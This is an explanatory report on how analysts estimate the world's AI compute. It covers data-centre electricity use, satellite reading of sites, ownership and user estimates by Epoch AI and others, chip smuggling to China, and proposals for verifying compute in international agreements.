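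Alex de Vries-Gao founded Digiconomist, a research company known for its estimates of Bitcoin's electricity use. In *Artificial intelligence* (2025), he estimated AI's electricity use from TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, which was in short supply in 2023 and 2024.

Analysts estimated that TSMC could package about 126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024, and that Nvidia and AMD took 57% of the two-year total. One wafer is enough to package 29 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, so the 115,059 wafers assigned to Hoppers in 2024 would have been enough for 3.34 million of them. Repeating this for the other models and multiplying by each chip's rated power gives a total of 3.8 gigawatts. The table shows the remaining steps from that figure. Its last column assumes that chips for TSMC's other customers, mainly Google, need as much power per wafer as Nvidia's and AMD's.

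| Quantity | Nvidia and AMD | All TSMC's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone, at rated power | 3.8 GW | 6.7 GW |
| With the rest of the server (× 1.79) | 6.8 GW | 12.0 GW |
| Average draw with cooling (× 0.65 × 1.2) | 5.3 GW | 9.4 GW |
| Electricity over a year | 46 TWh | 82 TWh |

The 0.65 is the utilisation rate, here the share of rated power the machines draw on average. De Vries-Gao tried values from 0.55 to 0.75, which change the result by about 15% either way. That is less than the gap between the two columns, which depends on chips whose size and power Google's supplier doesn't publish. De Vries-Gao calls analysts' estimates "a last resort", since nobody outside TSMC and its customers can check them.

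If TSMC doubled its packaging capacity again in 2025, as it planned, the average draw would reach 23 gigawatts by the end of that year. Epoch AI's estimate of 30 gigawatts is for full load. Average draw is usually 60 to 80% of full load, which would be 18 to 24 gigawatts, so the two estimates are consistent. The first is based on packaging and the second mainly on company revenue. Both assume that every chip is in service, so the true figure is lower.

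The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the most widely used total for data centre electricity use. It estimated that all data centres consumed 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, excluding cryptocurrency mining. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that consumption grew 17% the following year, which implies about 485 terawatt-hours, or an average of 55 gigawatts.

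Dividing AI's 30 gigawatts by this 55 would overstate AI's share of the electricity used in the world's data centres, putting it at more than half, because the 30 is peak capacity at the end of the year and the 55 is average use throughout it. If the chips in service during 2025 had an average capacity of 15 gigawatts and drew 70% of it, they would have used 92 terawatt-hours, or 19% of the total. De Vries-Gao's range for chips made in 2023 and 2024 is 11 to 20% of the 2024 total, or 9 to 17% of the larger 2025 total.

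The growth figures fit together less well. Electricity demand from AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, according to IEA figures reported by Enlit World. That year, the stock of AI chips tripled in H100-equivalents. Even if every chip sold before 2025 had been an H100 and every chip sold in 2025 had been as efficient as a B200, the stock's power needs would have doubled. Some of those chips had not yet been installed, and others went into data centres that also do ordinary computing and may fall outside the IEA's category. Either the installation delays were long or one of the two growth rates is wrong.

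Estimates of the electricity used by all data centres have also disagreed. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* compares the IEA's total with a higher one that relies on data from S&P, a market research firm. Cryptocurrency mining, which only the higher total includes, accounts for almost two-thirds of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in method. S&P starts from the capacity of buildings and has to assume how heavily operators use them, while the IEA starts from the computing equipment. Mytton finds in *AI data center energy in 2026* that estimates of past consumption now broadly agree, and warns against counting announced data centres as if they were already using electricity.

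### Reading a site from above

Satellite images can show where electricity is used, which world totals can't. Epoch AI distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse by its rows of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and electrical substation. Free images are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs, but counting fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

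The number of cooling units gives the site's power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead exists because the cooling also removes heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to model how a unit's capacity relates to features visible from above, such as the number and width of its fans. At one building in Google's data centre in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model estimated their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to 212 megawatts.

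Few checks are as good as that one. According to its specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit those same sites, so errors could be larger at new sites. More cautiously, Epoch AI estimates that the true IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the model's figure 80% of the time.

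Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is implausible for a building of that size. The method doesn't work at all on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

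Permits help catch such errors. In the United States, diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, which lists their number and capacity. Operators often install enough generators to run the whole site, so their combined capacity approximates the site's peak power. This method is becoming less reliable because some of the largest AI sites have much less backup. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six figures from different kinds of evidence, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

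Photographs can also help check what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from August still shows bare foundations at one end. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. After complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

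The same report is more cautious about measuring power. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity was 300 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for tracking construction than what happens afterwards, because a finished data centre looks much the same from month to month.

Thermal images could also show how busy a data centre is, because a busy one gives off more heat. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a site starts operating. Thermal images from satellites have mostly been too coarse for this, but HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across. That should be enough to see which buildings or large cooling units are warm. Estimating power use from these images would be harder,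 because weather and the type of cooling also affect how warm a site looks, and each image records only one moment. The images also can't show whether the chips are training a model or answering questions.

### Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei has a large data centre campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate its computing capacity, with little help from the company.

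The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few or no cooling towers, so they probably don't contain many AI chips, which produce far more heat than ordinary servers. That leaves four apparently finished buildings in the south and west zones, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. In one image, water vapour appears to be rising from a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts", which indicate that the blades were turning. By August 2026, three of the four buildings showed such signs. A local government notice implied that the fourth was complete but not yet operating.

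The 286 megawatts is the capacity of all four buildings when full. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lowers this to about 216 megawatts, or 170 for the three buildings in operation, because only about 76% of the racks in the surrounding district are reportedly occupied. This adjustment is a weak point, because the district average may not apply to Huawei's newest buildings. If the three operating buildings were full, they would be using closer to 225 megawatts.

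Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a building. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei fills each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. On that assumption, the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, so the upper bound is almost four times the lower bound, compared with less than one and a half times for a typical estimate of Nvidia's quarterly sales.

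Cottier and Bye checked the result against Huawei's estimated sales. The site would have taken about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. A share of 5% or 20% would have been just as plausible, so the check rules out only a very large error. The assumption about chips matters most when the owner could have bought from several suppliers. If the same 170 megawatts powered Nvidia B200s, the site would have the capacity of about 206,000 H100s, well above the top of the interval. Huawei is unlikely to fill its flagship site with a competitor's chips, but an analyst could not rule out Nvidia chips at most other Chinese companies' sites.

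### How much of the world's compute has been located

Adding up individual sites gives a world total only if analysts can find nearly all of them. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues used company announcements, lists of supercomputers and reports about AI models to compile a census of about 500 systems built since 2019. They compared it with estimates of chip production and ownership and concluded that it covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity as of March 2025.

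Coverage varied greatly between chips and owners:

| Chips or owner | Share included in the census |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 20 to 37% |
| AMD MI300 | 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | 8 to 16% |
| Google TPUs | less than 4% |
| Meta's H100s | 43% |
| Google's H100s | 5% |
| Apple's H100s | none |

Pilz and colleagues explain the gaps mainly by what companies gain from publicity. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and like to advertise big installations. Google used its TPUs itself, so it had less reason to describe them. Companies that announce their largest system may never mention the smaller ones, and Chinese owners may keep quiet to avoid attention from American regulators. The census found about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs, so it was much better at finding well-known systems than typical ones.

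Satellite images and permits have raised coverage because they don't require the owner to announce anything. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the group's newer database covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute with only 86 sites. By 3 December, it covered 46%. It now includes just under 100 sites, which together have about 15 gigawatts of IT power, or 20 gigawatts including cooling and other facility loads. The newer database covers a larger share with fewer sites partly because AI companies now build much bigger ones.

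Epoch AI's 46% coverage estimate has a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Because Epoch AI can't count chips in sites it hasn't found, it calculates coverage by dividing the compute it has located by the amount it believes is in operation, based on chip sales. The site database therefore can't confirm the sales total, though it could show that the total is too low if the located chips ever exceeded it. The remaining sites will be harder to find because many are probably smaller than 100 megawatts, and some are in ordinary buildings with nothing distinctive on the roof.

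### What governments require companies to report

Utilities bill data centres for the electricity they use, so accurate figures exist for most sites. Few of those figures are public, and fewer still separate AI from other computing. Google's researchers reported that AI made up 10 to 15% of the company's energy use from 2019 to 2021. De Vries-Gao writes that the company has since stopped publishing the split and called the distinction "not meaningful".

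The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose how much energy they used in training. Most other environmental reporting is voluntary under the Act, so the required disclosures leave out inference, which used most of Google's AI electricity even before chatbots became popular. A separate EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use every year to a European database, except for sites that serve only defence or civil protection. The public sees combined figures rather than those for each site. Officials with access to the full reports would still have to work out which sites run AI.

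The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's last comprehensive count put data centres at 4.4% of US electricity use in 2023. The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* cites a later IEA figure of roughly 7%, above the 6% the agency had expected for 2026. Demand is growing so fast that a detailed count made every few years is soon out of date.

The US government has also tried to collect data from Bitcoin miners directly. In early 2024, the Energy Information Administration used an emergency procedure to order them to report their electricity use. A mining company and a trade group sued, and the agency abandoned the survey within weeks. The lawsuit concerned the procedure, so a survey introduced in the normal way might have survived. Analysts could still use the hashrate, but they would have no equivalent for AI if companies defeated a similar survey.

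### Mining sites that now run AI

AI companies want sites that already have a large grid connection, and Bitcoin miners have many. CoreWeave's data centres in Denton, Texas, and Marble, North Carolina, occupy sites where Core Scientific used to mine Bitcoin. TeraWulf, another miner, has added AI buildings to its Lake Mariner site in New York State. Epoch AI estimates that Denton went from no AI chips in December 2024 to about 130,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, and that Lake Mariner had about 110,000 by the end of May.

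The size of a site's power supply doesn't show whether the power goes to mining or AI. A hundred megawatts could run about 3.5 exahashes per second of mining machines, at the average efficiency in Cambridge's 2024 survey, or B200s equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. If an owner is converting a mine in stages and half the buildings still hold mining machines, an analyst who assumes all the power goes to AI will badly overestimate the site's AI compute.

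Satellite images usually help show whether a site has switched from Bitcoin mining to AI. Miners can shut down when the power fails, so they have little need for backup generators, and many cool their machines with ordinary fans. An AI operator typically adds chillers and rows of diesel generators. Bitcoin's hashrate would also fall when the mining machines stopped, but a single 100-megawatt site supplies only about a third of one percent of the network's total. Random variation in how quickly miners find blocks would hide a drop that small, even in a thirty-day average.

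## Can estimates show where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them?

Analysts have used satellite images and permits to locate slightly less than half of the world's AI compute. To estimate how all of it is divided, they also need customs records, company accounts, leaked memos and court cases. Their estimates are fairly good for the largest owners, weaker for users, and weakest for chips that smugglers have hidden.

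### Counting chips at the border

TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, and other companies build them into servers there, in Mexico and elsewhere. Nearly every chip therefore crosses a border before it reaches a data centre, and customs offices record the crossing. In principle, anyone can work out how many chips a country has gained:

chips added = imports − exports + domestic production

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate that 72% of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. Epoch AI first published these figures in October 2026.

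Customs records are poorly suited to this because officials classify goods by broad codes. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* uses one code for all processors and another for servers and similar machines. World Trade Atlas (2026) notes that such codes can't separate AI chips from ordinary ones, and that its own data list Taiwan's exports under "Other Asia". American codes are more detailed. *Trade in AI-Related Products* uses a language model to identify the codes for goods that go into AI infrastructure, and finds that these goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Imports of them grew by 73% from 2023, compared with 3% for all other goods, so AI is very likely the cause. But the category covers everything used to build and run AI data centres, not only chips.

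Many chips also arrive inside other products. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025), the United States reports only about $40 billion of chip imports, 3% of the world's, although it uses far more chips than that. An analyst therefore has to count servers too, but can't tell from a server's declared value which chips it contains. A billion dollars' worth of servers could contain 40,000 H100s at $25,000 each, 24,000 B200s at $42,000 each (with the computing power of about 60,000 H100s), or no AI chips at all.

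Re-exports can also make chips appear to be in the wrong place. Hong Kong was the largest importer of processors in 2023, mainly because traders there send them elsewhere. Subtracting exports corrects for this if the traders declare them accurately, but the result still depends on when the goods move. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting to go to mainland China. They would amount to about 2% of the roughly 30 million H100-equivalents that existed in mid-2026, so mainland China's share depends noticeably on whether they have crossed the border.

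Trade figures can also be accurate without showing why goods moved. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Malaysia was attracting large data centres at the time, but it was also a suspected route for smuggling chips into China, and the figures fit either explanation.

A list of known AI computing clusters offers a rough check on the customs-based shares. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* adds up 482 clusters from another Epoch AI database and puts 77.6% of their computing power in the United States and 10.8% in China. These shares are close to the customs-based ones, but the match for China may be partly luck, because such lists are incomplete and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data as lower bounds.

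### Dividing sales among owners

To estimate who owns the chips, Epoch AI starts with its sales totals and assigns each company a share. For Nvidia's chips, it bases the shares on Nvidia's statements, analysts' estimates, press reports of big purchases, companies' capital spending and its own study of large data centres. It gives the total and each share a range, then combines the ranges by repeated random sampling, as it does for sales. It counts chips the named companies didn't buy as "Other".

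Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which almost 4 million were its own TPUs. Ownership of TPUs is easy to estimate because Google had kept nearly all of them, but dividing Nvidia's sales among dozens of large customers takes more guesswork.

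Epoch AI uses the term "ownership" informally. It counts chips as a company's even if the company shares the data centre with outside investors or has used it as security for a loan. It counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that rents them out.

The method is prone to bookkeeping errors. In April 2026, nine days after publishing the ownership data, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other" and so had counted them twice. The error added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total, which made every named company's share slightly too small. Google's 5 million, for example, is 25% of 20 million but 24% of 21 million.

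The sales figures could expose this mistake because the owners' chips have to add up to the number sold. But if Epoch AI credited Microsoft with 300,000 chips that Amazon had bought, the total would still be right, and the sales figures wouldn't reveal the error.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute by this count, about half of China's share according to customs records. The shares differ partly because the ownership figure originally left out smuggled chips. Epoch AI added them at the end of April, which should reassign chips from other owners to China without raising the world total.

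### From owners to users

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Google, by contrast, owns more chips than its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses. Its other chips serve cloud customers or run products such as search and advertising. The table shows the steps in Epoch AI's estimate, from what Google owned at the end of 2025 to what DeepMind used.

| Google's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom |
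|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | 4.98 million | 4.25 to 5.85 million | 1.4 |
| In operation | 3.42 million | 2.62 to 4.55 million | 1.7 |
| Used by DeepMind or to run its models | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 2.5 |

The second row allows for the delay between buying chips and running them. For the third row, Epoch AI relied on a statement by the chief financial officer of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that about half of Alphabet's AI compute served the cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total.

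Some evidence supports those guesses. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research, almost as much as the $19 billion OpenAI spent on all its research and development. But that money also paid for staff and data, and Google's chips cost it much less than OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia's.

The evidence for Meta is even weaker. The mid-2025 estimate that its chips were split about evenly between AI models and recommendations came from passing remarks on a podcast. Epoch AI assumed that Meta's AI lab used between 33% and 80% of the company's operating compute, a range it calls "pretty rough" and "vibe-sy".

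Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the five leading developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
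| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in two well-studied data centres in Memphis. DeepMind could have had more compute than OpenAI or barely half as much.

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million operating worldwide if chips take three months to go into service. If the delay is six months, 12 million were operating. Fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips would also have been running, which lowers the five developers' total to about 5.6 million, or 47%. Without that adjustment, their share would be 51%. Epoch AI's finding that the five probably had less than half of the world's operating compute therefore holds with either delay, though only narrowly with the longer one. Smaller developers, recommendation systems, and models for video, biology and robotics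 probably account for much of the rest.

It isn't always clear which company to count as the user. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres. OpenAI used to receive 20% of that revenue and didn't pay for the computing, so Epoch AI leaves that computing out of OpenAI's total. Anthropic pays for the computing when Amazon and Google sell access to its models, so Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's total. Treating the two companies alike would change the estimates of their computing by perhaps 10 to 25%.

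### Two answers for Anthropic

Two reasonable pieces of evidence give very different pictures of Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion.

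Epoch AI suggests several explanations, and simple arithmetic shows how much some of them could contribute.

Anthropic's chips do less computing per megawatt than OpenAI's because about half of Anthropic's power goes to Amazon's Trainium2 chips. After accounting for this, Epoch AI still estimates that Anthropic has 68% as much computing power as OpenAI.

Timing may matter too, since the power figures describe the end of 2025 and the spending figures cover the whole year. Anthropic's spending rose 2.7-fold from 2024 and OpenAI's rose 2.4-fold. If both grew steadily, their annual rates of spending were about $10.8 billion and $24.5 billion by the end of 2025, which raises Anthropic's spending only from 42% to 44% of OpenAI's. Timing could explain more if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year.

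Price differences could explain most of the gap. Dividing those year-end rates by Epoch AI's chip estimates gives about $1.03 an hour per H100-equivalent for Anthropic and $1.60 for OpenAI. Anthropic rents many Google and Amazon chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a comparable Nvidia chip, so Anthropic could be paying $1.03 if Google and Amazon pass on much of the saving. The two companies may also have counted their costs differently.

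The capacity of known data centres supports the higher estimate. At $1.60 an hour for each H100-equivalent, Anthropic's spending would have covered about 770,000 of them. Amazon's sites in Indiana and Mississippi alone had about 670,000. Assuming Anthropic used nearly all of both sites, only 100,000 would be left to cover Amazon's other sites and everything it rented from Google, which seems too few. The competitor that wrote the memo was addressing its own investors, so it had more reason to understate Anthropic's capacity than to exaggerate it. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million relies mainly on the memo and has a wide interval, but it is probably closer to the truth than the estimate based on spending.

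### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggling around those restrictions is the hardest thing to estimate from public evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it using both the chips that disappear from legal supply chains and the chips on sale in China.

The diversion estimate starts with a list of public allegations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nine-tenths of this. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and the missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100s.

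Epoch AI then reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. In the Supermicro case, the indictment states that $510 million of servers reached China and implies that most of the others did too, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers did.

Finally, it allows for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

total smuggled = known chips that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

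Epoch AI's median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, and its median detection rate is about 25%. Together these imply that roughly 130,000 of the known chips reached China. In the table, that number stays fixed and only the detection rate changes.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 |

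The answers differ by a factor of eight, nearly as much as the two ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval for diversion (180,000 to 1.6 million). Epoch AI's range for the detection rate starts at 10%, but its upper end is 80% in the main text and 60% in a footnote. Epoch AI was guided by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) rather than by data on chips. It reasoned that catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The analogy is sensible, but there is no evidence of how many smugglers are never caught.

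The resale estimate avoids the detection rate by counting sellers:

chips smuggled per year = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of smuggled chips that go through sellers

The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers for that year, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Using middle values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, these sellers would handle 120,000 chips. If 82% of smuggled chips go through such sellers, the total number smuggled is about 146,000. The full model gives a higher average because a few sellers are probably much bigger than the rest.

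The resale method gives 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined the two estimates to get 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined interval is narrower partly because Epoch AI averaged random results from the two models, and the average is very low only if both results are low. That is reasonable if the two models' errors are unrelated. But both models depend heavily on journalists' reports, and some of the chips that reporters saw on sale in China may be the same ones that prosecutors say Supermicro's employees diverted. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat greater than the interval indicates.

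### Other smuggling estimates

Two earlier estimates were lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, modelled two smuggling routes for 2024. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, cloud companies set up as fronts place large orders and pass on some of the chips. The median estimate was about 140,000 smuggled chips, but the true number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with a claimed total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though sellers may have overstated what they had.

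ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. The table shows median estimates in H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The first two figures for 2024 come from the same CNAS count. ChinaTalk treated every chip as an H100, while Epoch AI's conversion is lower because it accounts for CNAS's assumption that about a third were older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed more of the newer B200s than ChinaTalk did. Epoch AI's yearly medians don't add up exactly to its total because medians of skewed estimates generally don't.

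The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's result and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. A mistake in CNAS's assumptions about sellers could therefore affect all three. The estimates are also sensitive to single events. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 until the Supermicro case became public, which raised it by 30%.

The estimates' units are also easy to confuse. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for the two years, which is consistent with both Epoch AI's count of 466,000 actual chips and ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

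### A gap in Malaysia's trade records

Trade records offer a check that doesn't depend on prosecutors or reporters. When one country exports goods to another, both should record them. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports there.

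Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap well. An exporter in Malaysia has good reason to hide a shipment of restricted chips, but the buyer in China has less reason to, because selling them there is legal. Legal trade could also explain some of the gap. If a server made in Malaysia travels through Hong Kong, China may record Malaysia as its origin while Malaysia records Hong Kong as its destination.

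At the prices and mix of chips in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy servers equivalent to about 180,000 H100s. If Chinese customs recorded black-market prices, which can be twice as high, the number would be closer to 90,000. Either number is plausible for one route if Epoch AI's total of 660,000 is right. Neither should be added to that total, because the servers may include the chips missing from Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia.

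False declarations can create such gaps. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers, worth 52.9 million ringgit, that the shipper had declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026)). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another seizure, of servers labelled as electric components. If officers had missed these shipments, the servers would have appeared in the statistics under the wrong code.

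Records of individual shipments are much better evidence, but they cover very little of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, less than half of one percent of the Malaysian gap. Serial numbers can be even more precise. The Star's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, a server maker, matched servers reportedly found in Shanghai to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte could do this only after someone had found the servers and read their serial numbers.

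### Renting chips across borders

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing them. Fortune (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the finished models home. Customs records would correctly place those chips in Malaysia, and ownership data would assign them to whoever ran the data centre, but neither would show that the user was Chinese. Hidden Bitcoin mining in China created the reverse problem, because the machines were in China but seemed to be abroad.

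Such rentals are generally legal under American rules, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its estimates for China. ChinaTalk included them when it added up China's supply:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
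| Chips abroad that Chinese users can rent | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The first three rows add up to 1.8 million, or 9% of the world's 20 million, which fits the customs-based share of about 10%. Including rented chips raises China's share to 14%. Both shares can be correct, because the 9% covers chips in China and the 14% covers chips that Chinese companies can use.

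The rental figure is the largest in the table and the least reliable. ChinaTalk estimated the size of clusters that Chinese companies had built or reserved abroad, above all one that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses in the Malaysian state of Johor. It then multiplied the result to allow for unreported deals. ChinaTalk calls this estimate "the mother of all uncertainties", yet its interval spans only a factor of three, compared with seven for smuggling, so it is probably too narrow.

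The delay in sending data over long distances seems unlikely to stop Chinese developers from training large models on rented chips, though ChinaTalk cites it as a reason to doubt that they can. Training needs fast connections between the chips, but the developer can be far from them, and the engineers in Malaysia had brought their data with them.

Cloud companies' billing records could narrow the estimate considerably. But when ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their compute served companies based in China, none would say.

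## What would turn estimates into monitoring?

Much of what a monitor would want to know is already in company records. For example, the cloud companies that wouldn't tell ChinaTalk how much compute their Chinese customers rent could have looked it up in their billing records. Monitoring means collecting such records and checking them well enough to catch anyone who lies.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in detail that governments can do this. They point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects. In their view, compute is easier to govern than the other three because it is detectable, excludable (a seller can keep a chip from a particular buyer) and quantifiable, and because a few companies dominate the main steps in making chips.

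### Do the four properties hold?

The concentrated supply chain is the strongest of the four, because a monitor could start counting at the few factories that make processors and memory for the American designers. Huawei is the main exception. Its output is small compared with Nvidia's, but much of it comes from factories that American officials can't inspect.

Larger sites are easier to detect, and one that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide. But by December 2026 Epoch AI had located only about 46% of the world's AI compute. Finding a site also reveals little about what its chips are computing.

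Chips are most excludable before their first sale, when the seller can refuse to supply them. After that, the buyer can resell a chip or rent it to someone in another country, who can then use its computing power without owning it.

Owners of AI chips can easily measure and report their computing power, because their software can record how long each chip works. Verifying it is much harder for everyone else, although Sastry and colleagues write that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". For example, Epoch AI corrected its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips only after Amazon published a figure, and no outsider has checked that figure.

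The four properties make it fairly easy to count chips as they leave the factory, harder to track them afterwards, and hardest to know what they are used for.

### How much a monitor would have to account for

Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier models. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would take 69 million hours to perform that many, so about 32,000 H100s could do it in 90 days.

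*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, lets a verifier check it, and has to show that the unexplained hours are too few for a banned training run. The table gives the largest share of a fleet's time that could stay unexplained over 90 days. The last column uses a limit of 10^25 operations, above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks.

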